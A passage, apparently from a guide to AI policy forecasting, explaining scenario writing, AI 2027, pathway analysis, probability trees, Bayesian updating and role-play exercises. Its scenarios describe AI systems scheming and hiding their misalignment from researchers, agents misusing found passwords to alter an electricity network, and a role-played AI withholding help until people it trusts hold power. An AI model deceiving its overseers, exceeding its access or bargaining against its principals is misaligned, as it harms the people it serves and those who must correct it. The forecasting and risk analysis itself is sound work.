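A writer can also start from the outcome and work backward, asking what must have happened just before each step, until the chain reaches the present. For the invented question, a 30-day halt has to begin by 1 November 2027. In "Ordered withdrawal", a regulator must have gathered its evidence by then, and legislators must already have given it the power to act. If a law takes several months to pass, legislators must start before any incident in the autumn, perhaps in response to the break-ins of 2026.

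*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, describes a similar discovery. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the authors realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

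Working backwards from an outcome helps a writer find deadlines and missing conditions. But the writer can nearly always find some route to the outcome, and finding one shows only that the outcome is possible. A writer who works forwards and always picks the most likely next move may never reach a rare outcome that matters. It makes sense to work backwards first, to find out what an outcome requires, and then forwards, to see whether anyone would do what it requires.

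### The making of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again.

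About 25 tabletop exercises informed the writing, and more than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives looser figures of "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers. Either way, this is a lot of criticism for a forecast, although people who comment on a draft don't necessarily agree with it.

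The team also published five supporting forecasts on computing power, the date when AI can replace the best human programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI firms. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these supplements turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. Kokotajlo later recalled that the computing figures went straight into the scenario, while the team used the forecasts of dates and speed mostly to check that the story was reasonable.

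The plot follows OpenBrain, which is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and uses its own models to speed up its research. After the theft of Agent-2, the US government tightens security at the firm and tries to sabotage its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it quietly undermines the research that might expose this. An employee leaks a memo about the evidence of misalignment to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model while DeepCent is two months behind.

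The scenario splits at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. The team wrote this ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the "slowdown" ending, they returned to the same decision and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Because they worked partly backwards from that outcome, the presence of two endings does not mean they thought both equally likely.

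AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation. It presents the scenario as one of many possible futures and notes where its authors become less confident. The scenario mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development, and the authors thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

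A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 corrects a common misreading of its title. At publication, 2027 was its writers' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely single year can come before the median when more than half of the total probability lies in later years.

### Looking for pitfalls

After finishing a draft, the writer rereads it and asks at each step what people could miss, hide, steal, misread or rush, and who could still correct the problem. The events below come from *AI 2027*, and the last column suggests who could have intervened.

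| Question | Event in the scenario | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| What could people miss? | Agent-3 fabricates less data as training continues. It may have become more honest or better at lying, and OpenBrain's staff cannot tell which. | Researchers delay the next model until they can tell the difference. |
| What could someone hide? | OpenBrain has agreed to show British testers its models before deployment, but counts only external deployment. It keeps Agent-3 in-house, so in May 2027 the British still know nothing about it. | British officials insist that the agreement cover internal use. |
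| What could someone steal? | China copies Agent-2 soon after the US government adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. | Executives, who already know that their defences cannot stop a state, strengthen them a year earlier. |
| What could people misread? | Probes of Agent-4's internal activity detect signs of deception, but the probes also give false alarms. | Company leaders go back to Agent-3 while researchers investigate. |
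| What could people rush? | The committee considers Agent-4 with a rival two months behind. | Diplomats negotiate a joint stop before the committee has to choose. |

A correction is realistic only if someone learns of the problem in time and has the authority to act. OpenBrain's safety team knows about the evidence against Agent-4 but cannot switch it off. The committee can, but its members hear conflicting interpretations of the evidence. It is better to write down the answers to questions such as who may decide and who can overrule them, because every concrete scenario contains such answers even when they are unstated, as one commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out.

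### A pathway for the invented question

The following pathway turns "Ordered withdrawal" into eight steps. The firms and events are invented, but the three-month lead that Firm A has over Firm B comes from an informal poll. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI firms, how large a lead a company would have when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

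1. **January 2027.** Firm A gives most of the programming for its next model to AI agents, because it expects Firm B to do the same. It hires nobody extra to check their work. *Pitfall (missed):* reviewers overlook cases in which agents use passwords they come across, and the next model learns from records of that work. *Correction:* the head of security limits the number of agents to what the reviewers can check.
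2. **April 2027.** Firm B releases a model as good as anything Firm A sells. Firm A wants its customers back and cuts the safety tests on its new model from six weeks to two. *Pitfall (rushed):* outside testers see the model use a stray password once, but have no time to find out how often it happens. *Correction:* the executive who approves releases gives them another month.
3. **May 2027.** Legislators, who remember the break-ins of 2026, pass a law that lets a regulator order a dangerous model off the market from August. Developers persuade them to require documentary evidence of the danger.
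4. **June 2027.** Firm A releases the model, and thousands of businesses connect it to their internal systems.
5. **August 2027.** An agent working for a maintenance company finds a password to an electricity network and starts changing its settings. An engineer at the network notices and disconnects the agent before the power fails.
6. **Late August 2027.** Firm A finds similar behaviour at 11 other customers. It reports only the known case to the regulator and blames the customer's set-up. *Pitfall (hidden):* the regulator treats a pattern as an isolated mistake. *Correction:* an employee, another customer or the electricity company gives the regulator its own records.
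7. **October 2027.** The electricity company hands over its records, and the regulator demands the rest from Firm A. Firm B offers to take on Firm A's customers, so the regulator worries less about disruption. On 11 October it orders the model's withdrawal.
8. **November 2027.** Firm A retrains the model and satisfies the regulator. The model returns on 20 November after 40 days, and the answer to the question is "yes".

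A correction in January or April may prevent the near miss, and the answer is then probably "no". An honest report in August would make "yes" more likely, because the regulator could order the withdrawal sooner. A forecaster therefore can't assume that more careful firms mean fewer halts.

Timing matters almost as much. If the electricity company's lawyers held back its records for another four weeks, the withdrawal would begin on 8 November. Only 23 days of it would fall within the 12 months, so the answer would be "no" even if the model stayed off the market until Christmas.

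Firm A might also withdraw the model voluntarily. The audience in Kokotajlo's poll was thinking about slower research, not withdrawn products. But a third of a three-month lead is about 30 days, which is the threshold in the question, so a voluntary halt could easily fall just short. The regulator's order matters because under it Firm A no longer chooses how long the halt lasts.

Writing the last step also reveals a gap in the question. Firm A might sell a patched model under a new version number after two weeks, and the definition of a halt does not specify whether that would end the halt. The forecaster should decide this before the question opens.

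The law is probably the least likely step, because legislators would have to agree on it within six months. Since all eight steps must happen, this exact pathway is improbable even if each step is fairly likely.

### Scenario scrutiny

Pathways can also test policies. The AI Futures Project calls its version "scenario scrutiny". Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a problem that was hard to see in the abstract argument.

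One of its examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The example is set in the world of *AI 2027*, at the point where OpenBrain doubts whether Agent-4 is safe and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the model if it continues, but it gives up the lead if it stops. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does not resolve this choice.

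The authors accept that liability might work well against other dangers, such as criminal misuse, and that a modest policy need not solve everything. In the pathway above, for instance, the prospect of paying for a blackout might well have persuaded Firm A to keep its six weeks of tests. One story is not enough to reject a policy. For modest policies, the authors more usefully suggest finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to distort events to reach it.

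The test also includes a check on incentives. The writer asks whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that it does not claim the world is really in this state. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, but its author can still argue that the actor will do so. The reply is sound because it makes the irrational step an explicit assumption that others can challenge.

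The October 2025 post announced a scenario about what the US government should do. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published it as *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors recommend the deal and predict its effects.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the scenario, the United States makes good choices "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. For example, the team asked how much China could hide. It estimated that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

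Critics have found other weak points, including one that the policy itself creates. Under the deal, software progress stops in about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the extra computing power would make an uncontrolled surge in AI capabilities much faster.

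Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that make the deal attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. This objection is serious because the scenario assumes wise American choices. A scenario can reasonably assume that the government adopts the policy under test, but it still needs believable moves for the American firms and politicians who would lose from it. Critics could be this specific only because the authors had written down the details. The authors acknowledge that a plausible story is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a policy is good.

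*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), takes a different approach by deliberately leaving new UK government policy out of its five scenarios. Officials can then add a policy to each one and see what changes. This makes it harder for writers to build a scenario around a policy they already prefer.

### Objections to the method

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The concern is that vivid detail makes a story more convincing without adding evidence. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo distinguished forecasts from most fiction, whose authors want to entertain or prove a point, and said he writes a timeline that starts in the present and attaches dates to events.

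His reply answers the objection that scenarios are "fiction", because later events can show a dated claim to be wrong, but it does not answer the concern about persuasion. The AI Futures Project concedes that people judge easily imagined events to be more likely, and that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can mislead its own author. Zvi offers another defence in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, arguing that a scenario with no unlikely events would itself be very unlikely. This justifies including some surprises, but it does not justify believing in the particular ones an author has chosen.

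The blogger titotal raised a more technical objection, that the parameters in the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates lack support. The model starts from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to *AI 2027*, this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. *AI 2027* calculated that if the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI could handle tasks that would take a human several years.

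The early date depends on how much the trend accelerates, and a few years of data can't settle that. At a steady four months per doubling, the length of tasks AI can manage would double six times in the two years to March 2027, a 64-fold increase. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so to reach even one-year tasks by then, AI would have had to manage tasks of about 31 hours in March 2025, far longer than it could.

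The team has since corrected the work several times. In July 2025 it moved the model's median back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced a graph because of a mistake in the original curve. Later that month the AI Futures Project published a substantially revised model. Kokotajlo has also explained that the date in the story came first from his own judgement, supported by a crude early version of the model. So the plot did not depend on the published model, but that model also gives little independent support for the date. Titotal's objection to the dates stands, but it is less of a problem for the sequence of theft, race and disputed evidence, which could happen in a later year.

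In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Its characters can cure cancer and ageing by 2029 but have no protection against engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3 and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He adds that the risk of an attack partly failing could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

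Buterin's complaint is only partly fair about rivals. Before the split, China steals a model and pools its computing power, and the trailing American firms lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain. He is right about defenders. A world that can cure ageing but hasn't improved its defences against disease fails the project's own check on incentives, since nearly everyone would want that protection.

Better defences might not change the ending. Buterin says they work only if the leading AI does not control local security forces, cannot break into every country's systems at once and cannot talk people out of defending themselves. In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity before the committee meets. A writer who accepts Buterin's criticism would therefore let defenders act in every period and record which of their systems the leading AI already runs.

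## Assigning probabilities and updating them

A written pathway describes how a 30-day halt could happen. To estimate how likely the halt is, a forecaster also has to weigh that pathway against every other way the year could go, including ways nobody has written down.

### The remainder

The probabilities of a set of outcomes must add up to one if the outcomes don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A handful of scenarios rarely covers every possibility. The four scenarios chosen for the invented question are 4 of the 108 combinations of driver values. Convergence Analysis describes a much larger case, in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 drivers with 47 values between them. These form 15,116,544 combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios, and events may well match none of those four.

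The solution is to add a remainder, an extra outcome for "none of the above". Suppose a forecaster gives "Race continues" a probability of 0.15, "Ordered withdrawal" 0.05, "Joint stop" 0.02 and "State takeover" 0.01. These invented figures total 0.23, so the remainder is 0.77. If the forecaster forgot the remainder and scaled up the four probabilities to total 1, "Ordered withdrawal" would rise to 0.05 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.22, more than four times the original estimate, without any new evidence.

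The forecaster must also estimate the chance of a "yes" within the remainder, because developers can halt a model in futures that no scenario describes. A remainder as large as 0.77 suggests that the scenarios are too narrow to support a forecast. Each of the four scenarios fixes all five drivers, so scenarios that fix only one or two would cover more of the possibilities.

### The cost of detail

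The probability that two events both happen is:

> P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

"P(B given A)" means the probability of B if A has happened. For a longer chain, the forecaster multiplies by the probability of each further step, given all the steps before it. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A story can therefore be more likely wrong than right even when every step looks close to certain.

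A common objection to detailed scenarios is that they can seem more plausible than sparse ones, although each added event makes a scenario less probable. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock make this point in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). For example, someone might think that a war with China triggered by a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. That is impossible, because wars from any cause include those that start in the strait.

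The eight-step pathway for "Ordered withdrawal" shows how quickly the probability falls as steps are added. Suppose the new law has a 10% chance of passing in time and each of the other seven steps has a 70% chance, given what came before. The pathway's probability is 0.1 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.8%. This is compatible with the 5% assigned to "Ordered withdrawal", since the pathway is only one way for that scenario to happen. If the pathway's probability were 10%, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

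The objection is weaker when the steps share a cause. Suppose ten steps all depend on whether a firm is in a hurry, which is 90% likely. Each step has a 99% chance if the firm is in a hurry and a 9% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 90%. The chance that all ten happen is about 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 81%. A critic who multiplied the ten overall probabilities would get only 35%, by failing to raise the probability of the later steps once the early ones have happened.

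Other routes can lead to the same outcome. If 20 mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance, the outcome has a 20% chance, and ruling out one route lowers that by only one percentage point. A small risk also accumulates when it recurs. Convergence Analysis notes that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year implies a chance of about 63% over a century. The conjunction objection therefore applies to anyone who expects the exact plot of *AI 2027*, but a critic needs a different argument against someone who thinks an AI race will end badly by one route or another.

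### A tree for the invented question

A probability tree is used to calculate the probability of an outcome by adding the probabilities of all the routes to it. At each fork, the branches cover all the possibilities without overlapping. In the tree below, the first fork is whether a serious incident happens during the 12 months. If one does, the second fork is whether the developer discloses it promptly, which means telling the public or a regulator the full extent of the problem within 14 days.

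All the inputs are invented:

- A serious incident happens: 0.6.
- The developer promptly discloses it, given an incident: 0.5.
- A halt happens, given an incident and prompt disclosure: 0.4.
- A halt happens, given an incident without prompt disclosure: 0.1.
- A halt happens, given no incident: 0.05.

| Route to a "yes" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, prompt disclosure, halt | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
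| Incident, no prompt disclosure, halt | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| No incident, halt | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | **0.17** |

The forecast is therefore 17%. The most vivid pathway, an incident followed by disclosure by the developer and then a halt, accounts for 12 of the 17 percentage points. A forecaster who considered only that pathway would miss the other five. The eight-step pathway for "Ordered withdrawal" belongs in the second row because Firm A concealed 11 of its cases from the regulator.

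To see which input matters most, the forecaster changes one at a time within a range that seems reasonable. The ranges here are also invented:

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Prompt disclosure | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Halt after disclosure | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Halt without disclosure | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
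| Halt without an incident | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

The chance that a firm halts a model after disclosing a problem affects the forecast most, so it deserves the most research. The forecaster would want to know how often firms do this and how long the halts last, since an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September 2026 would be too short to count.

The last row has a small effect only because its range is narrow. If somebody concluded from Anthropic's caution in November 2026 that the chance of a halt without an incident was 0.25, the forecast would rise to 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25. The width of each range is also a judgement, and people tend to make ranges too narrow when they have only one story in mind.

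### Pathways with a shared driver

The forecaster can add the probabilities in this tree's rows because no year can belong to two rows. Pathways in published analyses often overlap, so adding their probabilities counts some futures twice.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war could add to catastrophic risk as AI improves. They use two models for the risk that such a conflict leads to war between great powers. The first is a chain with four factors:

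> frequency of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this escalates × chance that de-escalation fails

Their second model treats smaller conflicts as a multiplier on the background risk of a great-power crisis. A multiplier of 1 means these conflicts have no effect, and a higher value means they make relations between great powers less stable.

The chain model can explain why dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the superpowers. A single factor close to zero keeps the product close to zero. Kempkey and colleagues think the small factor was the last one, because leaders usually had hours to decide and could talk to each other. The record alone can't establish this, since a low chance of escalation would have produced the same result. They therefore cite other evidence that the pressure to escalate was real. In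 a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41.4% of them.

They also illustrate why each factor must be conditional on the ones before it. A great power that becomes deeply involved in a proxy war may take more care to keep its role deniable, which lowers the chance of escalation. An analyst who used the escalation rate from conflicts with open involvement would then overstate the risk. Estimates also depend on which past cases are counted. States honoured 23–30% of all treaty obligations to join an ally's war, but about 75% when researchers counted only specific military commitments.

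Both models include the spread of AI capabilities. Smaller conflicts become more dangerous and more likely to attract great powers when armed groups acquire these capabilities, and the military balance shifts when rival great powers acquire them from the same battlefields. Kempkey and colleagues warn that pathways with a common driver like this "risk being counted more than once".

Adding the probabilities of pathways that share a driver can substantially overstate the total risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose advanced AI weapons have a 0.3 chance of spreading widely. If they spread, each of two pathways to war has a 0.8 chance, and if they don't, neither can happen. Each pathway then has an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Adding the two gives 0.48, which is too high because war by either pathway requires the weapons to spread, and that has only a 0.3 chance. The correct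 calculation starts with the shared driver. If the weapons spread and the pathways are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Multiplying by the 0.3 chance of spread gives about 0.29.

Kempkey and colleagues avoid this mistake because they judge mainly the direction of each effect and never add the pathways into a total. They list five variables that recur across the pathways: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, great powers' perception of threats, the spread of capabilities and the erosion of norms. They also note that pathways can reinforce each other, so treating them separately could understate the total risk. Without numbers, it is impossible to tell which of the two errors is larger.

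A forecaster might write one pathway in which an AI agent damages a customer's network and another in which thieves steal a model, then add the chances that each leads to a halt. If both pathways begin with a developer that has too few security staff, the sum could count some of the same cases twice. The tree should therefore branch first on whether the developer has enough security staff.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

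A forecast made on 1 December should change as the year goes on. An indicator is an observable event or measurement that is more likely under one scenario than under another, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change it justifies:

> new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of old weight × likelihood for all scenarios)

A scenario's weight is its current probability. The likelihood is the chance of seeing the indicator if that scenario is the true one.

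For the invented question, three broad scenarios can cover every combination of drivers. In "open race", developers make no agreement and governments rely on voluntary commitments. In "government control", there is still no agreement, but governments impose binding rules or take over. In "mutual pause", developers agree to pause, whatever governments do. The indicator is that at least two leading developers publicly support a law on inspecting training runs by 31 March 2027. Firms that are moving towards an agreement would probably want such a law, because it would help them check on each other. All the figures are invented:

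| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood of indicator | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Government control | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Mutual pause | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.41** | **1.00** |

The least likely scenario narrowly becomes the most likely. If the deadline passes without such support, the forecaster uses the chances of *not* seeing the indicator (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2), and the weights become about 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Forecasters easily forget this second update because no event prompts it.

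The forecast for the question moves much less. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is 0.06 in an open race, 0.30 under government control and 0.25 in a mutual pause. The last figure is fairly low because developers can pause together without interrupting a run. With the old weights, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17, the same total as the tree. The new weights raise it to 0.22. If the indicator does not appear, it falls to about 0.13. These figures assume that the indicator affects the chance of a halt only by changing the scenario weights.

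### Choosing indicators and setting triggers

An indicator is useful if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Developers' support for an inspection law is four times as likely in a mutual pause as in an open race, so it distinguishes those two scenarios well. But it is only 1.6 times as likely in a mutual pause as under government control, so the forecaster needs another indicator to distinguish those two, such as whether rival developers have exchanged security staff.

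A good indicator is more likely in some scenarios than in others and has a reasonable chance of appearing early. The release of a stronger model would make headlines but would be a poor indicator. If its probabilities under the three scenarios were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9, the scenario weights would barely move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A signed treaty on training limits would distinguish clearly between the scenarios but would probably come too late to help.

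Two indicators can also share a cause. If a joint letter needs the signatures of two developers, the second signature adds no evidence to the first. A forecaster who counts each signature as a separate indicator, using the likelihoods above, raises the weight of "mutual pause" to 0.57, when it should be 0.39.

Scoblic and Tetlock trace the formal use of such signs to the early 1960s, when US intelligence listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies. They warn that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence of it everywhere. A statistical study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s also found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of current events. It helps to write down the likelihoods before the news arrives, and to include some indicators that would count against the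 favoured scenario.

A trigger ties an indicator to a decision. For example, a regulator might have to inspect any developer that halts a model. Training inspectors in advance costs £1 million, while hiring outsiders in a hurry costs £5 million. Training early is worthwhile if the probability of a halt is above 0.2 (£1 million ÷ £5 million), so the regulator waits at 0.17 and starts training at 0.22. In December, it can therefore adopt the rule that training begins in April if two leading developers support the inspection law by 31 March. The rule works only if the inspectors can be ready before a halt is likely to happen.

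In a RAND report drafted largely by language models and reviewed by human researchers, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing plans. One example is AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research, which would undermine any plan that assumes slow progress. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. People also dispute what a threshold means once a system crosses it.

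The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger starts a review with a deadline and a named person in charge. An automatic rule makes more sense for a cheap, reversible step such as training inspectors than for shutting down a model. Sarma and colleagues also match triggers to the type of decision. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability is demonstrated, while help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are measurable, if governments have already built the programmes.

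### Scenarios and forecasting tournaments

The calculations so far need many probabilities, and one person's guesses are a weak source for them. In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the chances of precisely worded events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining tournaments with scenarios by having forecasters assign probabilities to questions drawn from the scenarios.

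Scoblic and Tetlock see scenarios and forecasts as having opposite weaknesses. Scenarios cover so many futures that policymakers may not know which to prepare for. Forecasts are precise but narrow, and even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. They would therefore break each long-term scenario into a cluster of short-term questions. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

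Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". To see whether China was on course for triumph, they suggested asking whether it would control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America in Africa. If forecasters raised the probability of China controlling the island from 10% to 20%, that would be immediately useful to the US Navy, but national strategy should change only if forecasts for the whole set of questions moved in the same direction.

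The growth question shows how hard it is to choose good questions. A "yes" would have been strong evidence for "Triumphant China", but "no" was the likely answer even in that scenario, so getting it would have been only weak evidence against it.

A major advantage of the proposal is that a forecast can provide warning before an event happens. In the invented example, the old weights imply a 0.41 chance that two developers will support the inspection law. Suppose a good crowd of forecasters puts that chance at 0.7. The scenario planner can then average the two possible updates, giving a weight of 0.7 to the update for support and 0.3 to the update for no support. The weight of "mutual pause" becomes 0.7 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.07, or about 0.29, and the forecast of a halt rises from 0.17 to about 0.20.

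The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simpler version on a website called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, wrote three scenarios for 2025 from two drivers, tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the US AI industry:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the industry booms.
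- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the industry booms.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the industry declines.

They omitted the fourth combination because they and the experts they consulted thought it was unlikely. Omitting it is reasonable when comparing three scenarios, but it would need some probability for the weights to add up to one.

CSET then chose trends that would precede each scenario and found measures for each trend. For example, it measured tensions using trade, visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students, had registered as forecasters. CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection of past data and divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval to calculate a "trend departure". The crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below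 the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 0.9.

The average departure for the four measures of tension was 0.6. The crowd also expected more defence spending on AI research than past trends implied. Page and colleagues concluded that events were moving away from "Virtually Integrated" and that the other two scenarios were close in likelihood.

That conclusion depended on how much weight each trend received. Remote software jobs showed by far the largest departure, 5.2, and growth in remote work counted in favour of "Virtually Integrated". A simple average of all the trends, counted for or against each scenario, would have put "Virtually Integrated" first with about 0.9, ahead of "Tense Economic-Security Balance" at 0.3. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate a single number for each scenario because they had too few measurements and the choice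 of weights could magnify errors. Their caution was justified, but it also applies to their own ranking. They did not estimate how likely each trend would be under each scenario, so nobody could use Bayes' rule to turn the results into probabilities.

The forecasts of individual measurements did fairly well. On the 16 questions resolved by March 2021, the crowd's average error was 0.28 on the trend-departure scale, compared with 0.54 for the projections, according to CSET. The crowd was more accurate on nine questions, less accurate on two, and roughly tied on five. CSET noted that the sample was small and that some forecasters could have seen data from the period they were forecasting. The test also covered only the half of the method that relies on a crowd to improve on a trend line, and did not check whether the chosen measurements could identify the right scenario.

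A second trial addressed the problem that policymakers may not care about the questions forecasters answer. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) interviewed 17 people from defence, industry and universities about the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. He used their answers to choose 19 measurements, which both the interviewees and 382 Foretell users forecast. Ten interviewees expected the relationship to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse.

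The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measurements: public confidence in the military, large technology firms' revenue and the value of their defence contracts. On all three, the crowd sided with the less optimistic group. With so few people and so many measurements, one of those differences could easily be due to chance.

The groups also disagreed about causes. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. A crowd can forecast how strong the sector will be, but that forecast can't resolve the disagreement about its effect. In Bayesian terms, the crowd can estimate the probability of an indicator, but people may still disagree about how likely that indicator is under each scenario. Page presented the study as a proof of concept and hoped that such exercises would lead experts to adjust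 their expectations.

In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions, according to CSET. Choosing questions relevant to policymakers remained a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that earlier US intelligence tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over more useful ones. It recommends a new programme that would first ask experts which questions would expose their main uncertainties and disagreements.

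Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. A question about a 30-day halt suits them better because the answer arrives within a year. But employees of AI firms may have both inside knowledge and an interest in the result. Page and colleagues warned that forecasters could manipulate a tournament to promote the policies they want, so organisers of a tournament on AI halts should require participants to declare where they work.

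## Playing out an AI race with people in the roles

A written pathway contains only the moves its author thought of. The author also decides how each rival responds, and may leave out a response that would have defeated the plan. In a role-play, other people decide what each actor does, and some of them want the plan to fail.

In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the US government took over the leading American developer. The developer's AI, played by a participant, then refused to help build more capable models until people it trusted were in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The other players had to decide whether to give in to their own AI during the race. A writer working alone could have invented this refusal, but would also have had to invent the government's response, without another person to argue for it.

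*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) draws on earlier research to list the conditions that suit role play: the outcome depends on decisions that affect one another, nobody has a full list of the options, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. An AI race meets all of these conditions. The number of chips one firm will buy next year meets few of them, and forecasting it with a trend line would take less work.

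Each session follows only one course of events, and the same people might play it differently a week later. Role-play therefore gives a forecaster moves, replies and pitfalls to add to the pathways, but not their probabilities. It also helps only if players sometimes choose unlikely actions. Avin and colleagues suggest that one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening in reality.

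### Design choices that decide the outcome

If nobody plays an actor, it does only what the facilitator remembers to make it do. Early versions of Intelligence Rising, the best-documented AI race game, included many kinds of actor. Its designers found that actors who neither developed nor governed advanced AI had few moves and rarely changed the result, so they settled on governments and large technology firms. That may be reasonable for a race, but it can hide how an incident unfolds. In the invented "Ordered withdrawal" pathway, for example, the regulator acts because an electricity company hands over its records, and a game with four teams of governments and technology firms would have no one to play that company.

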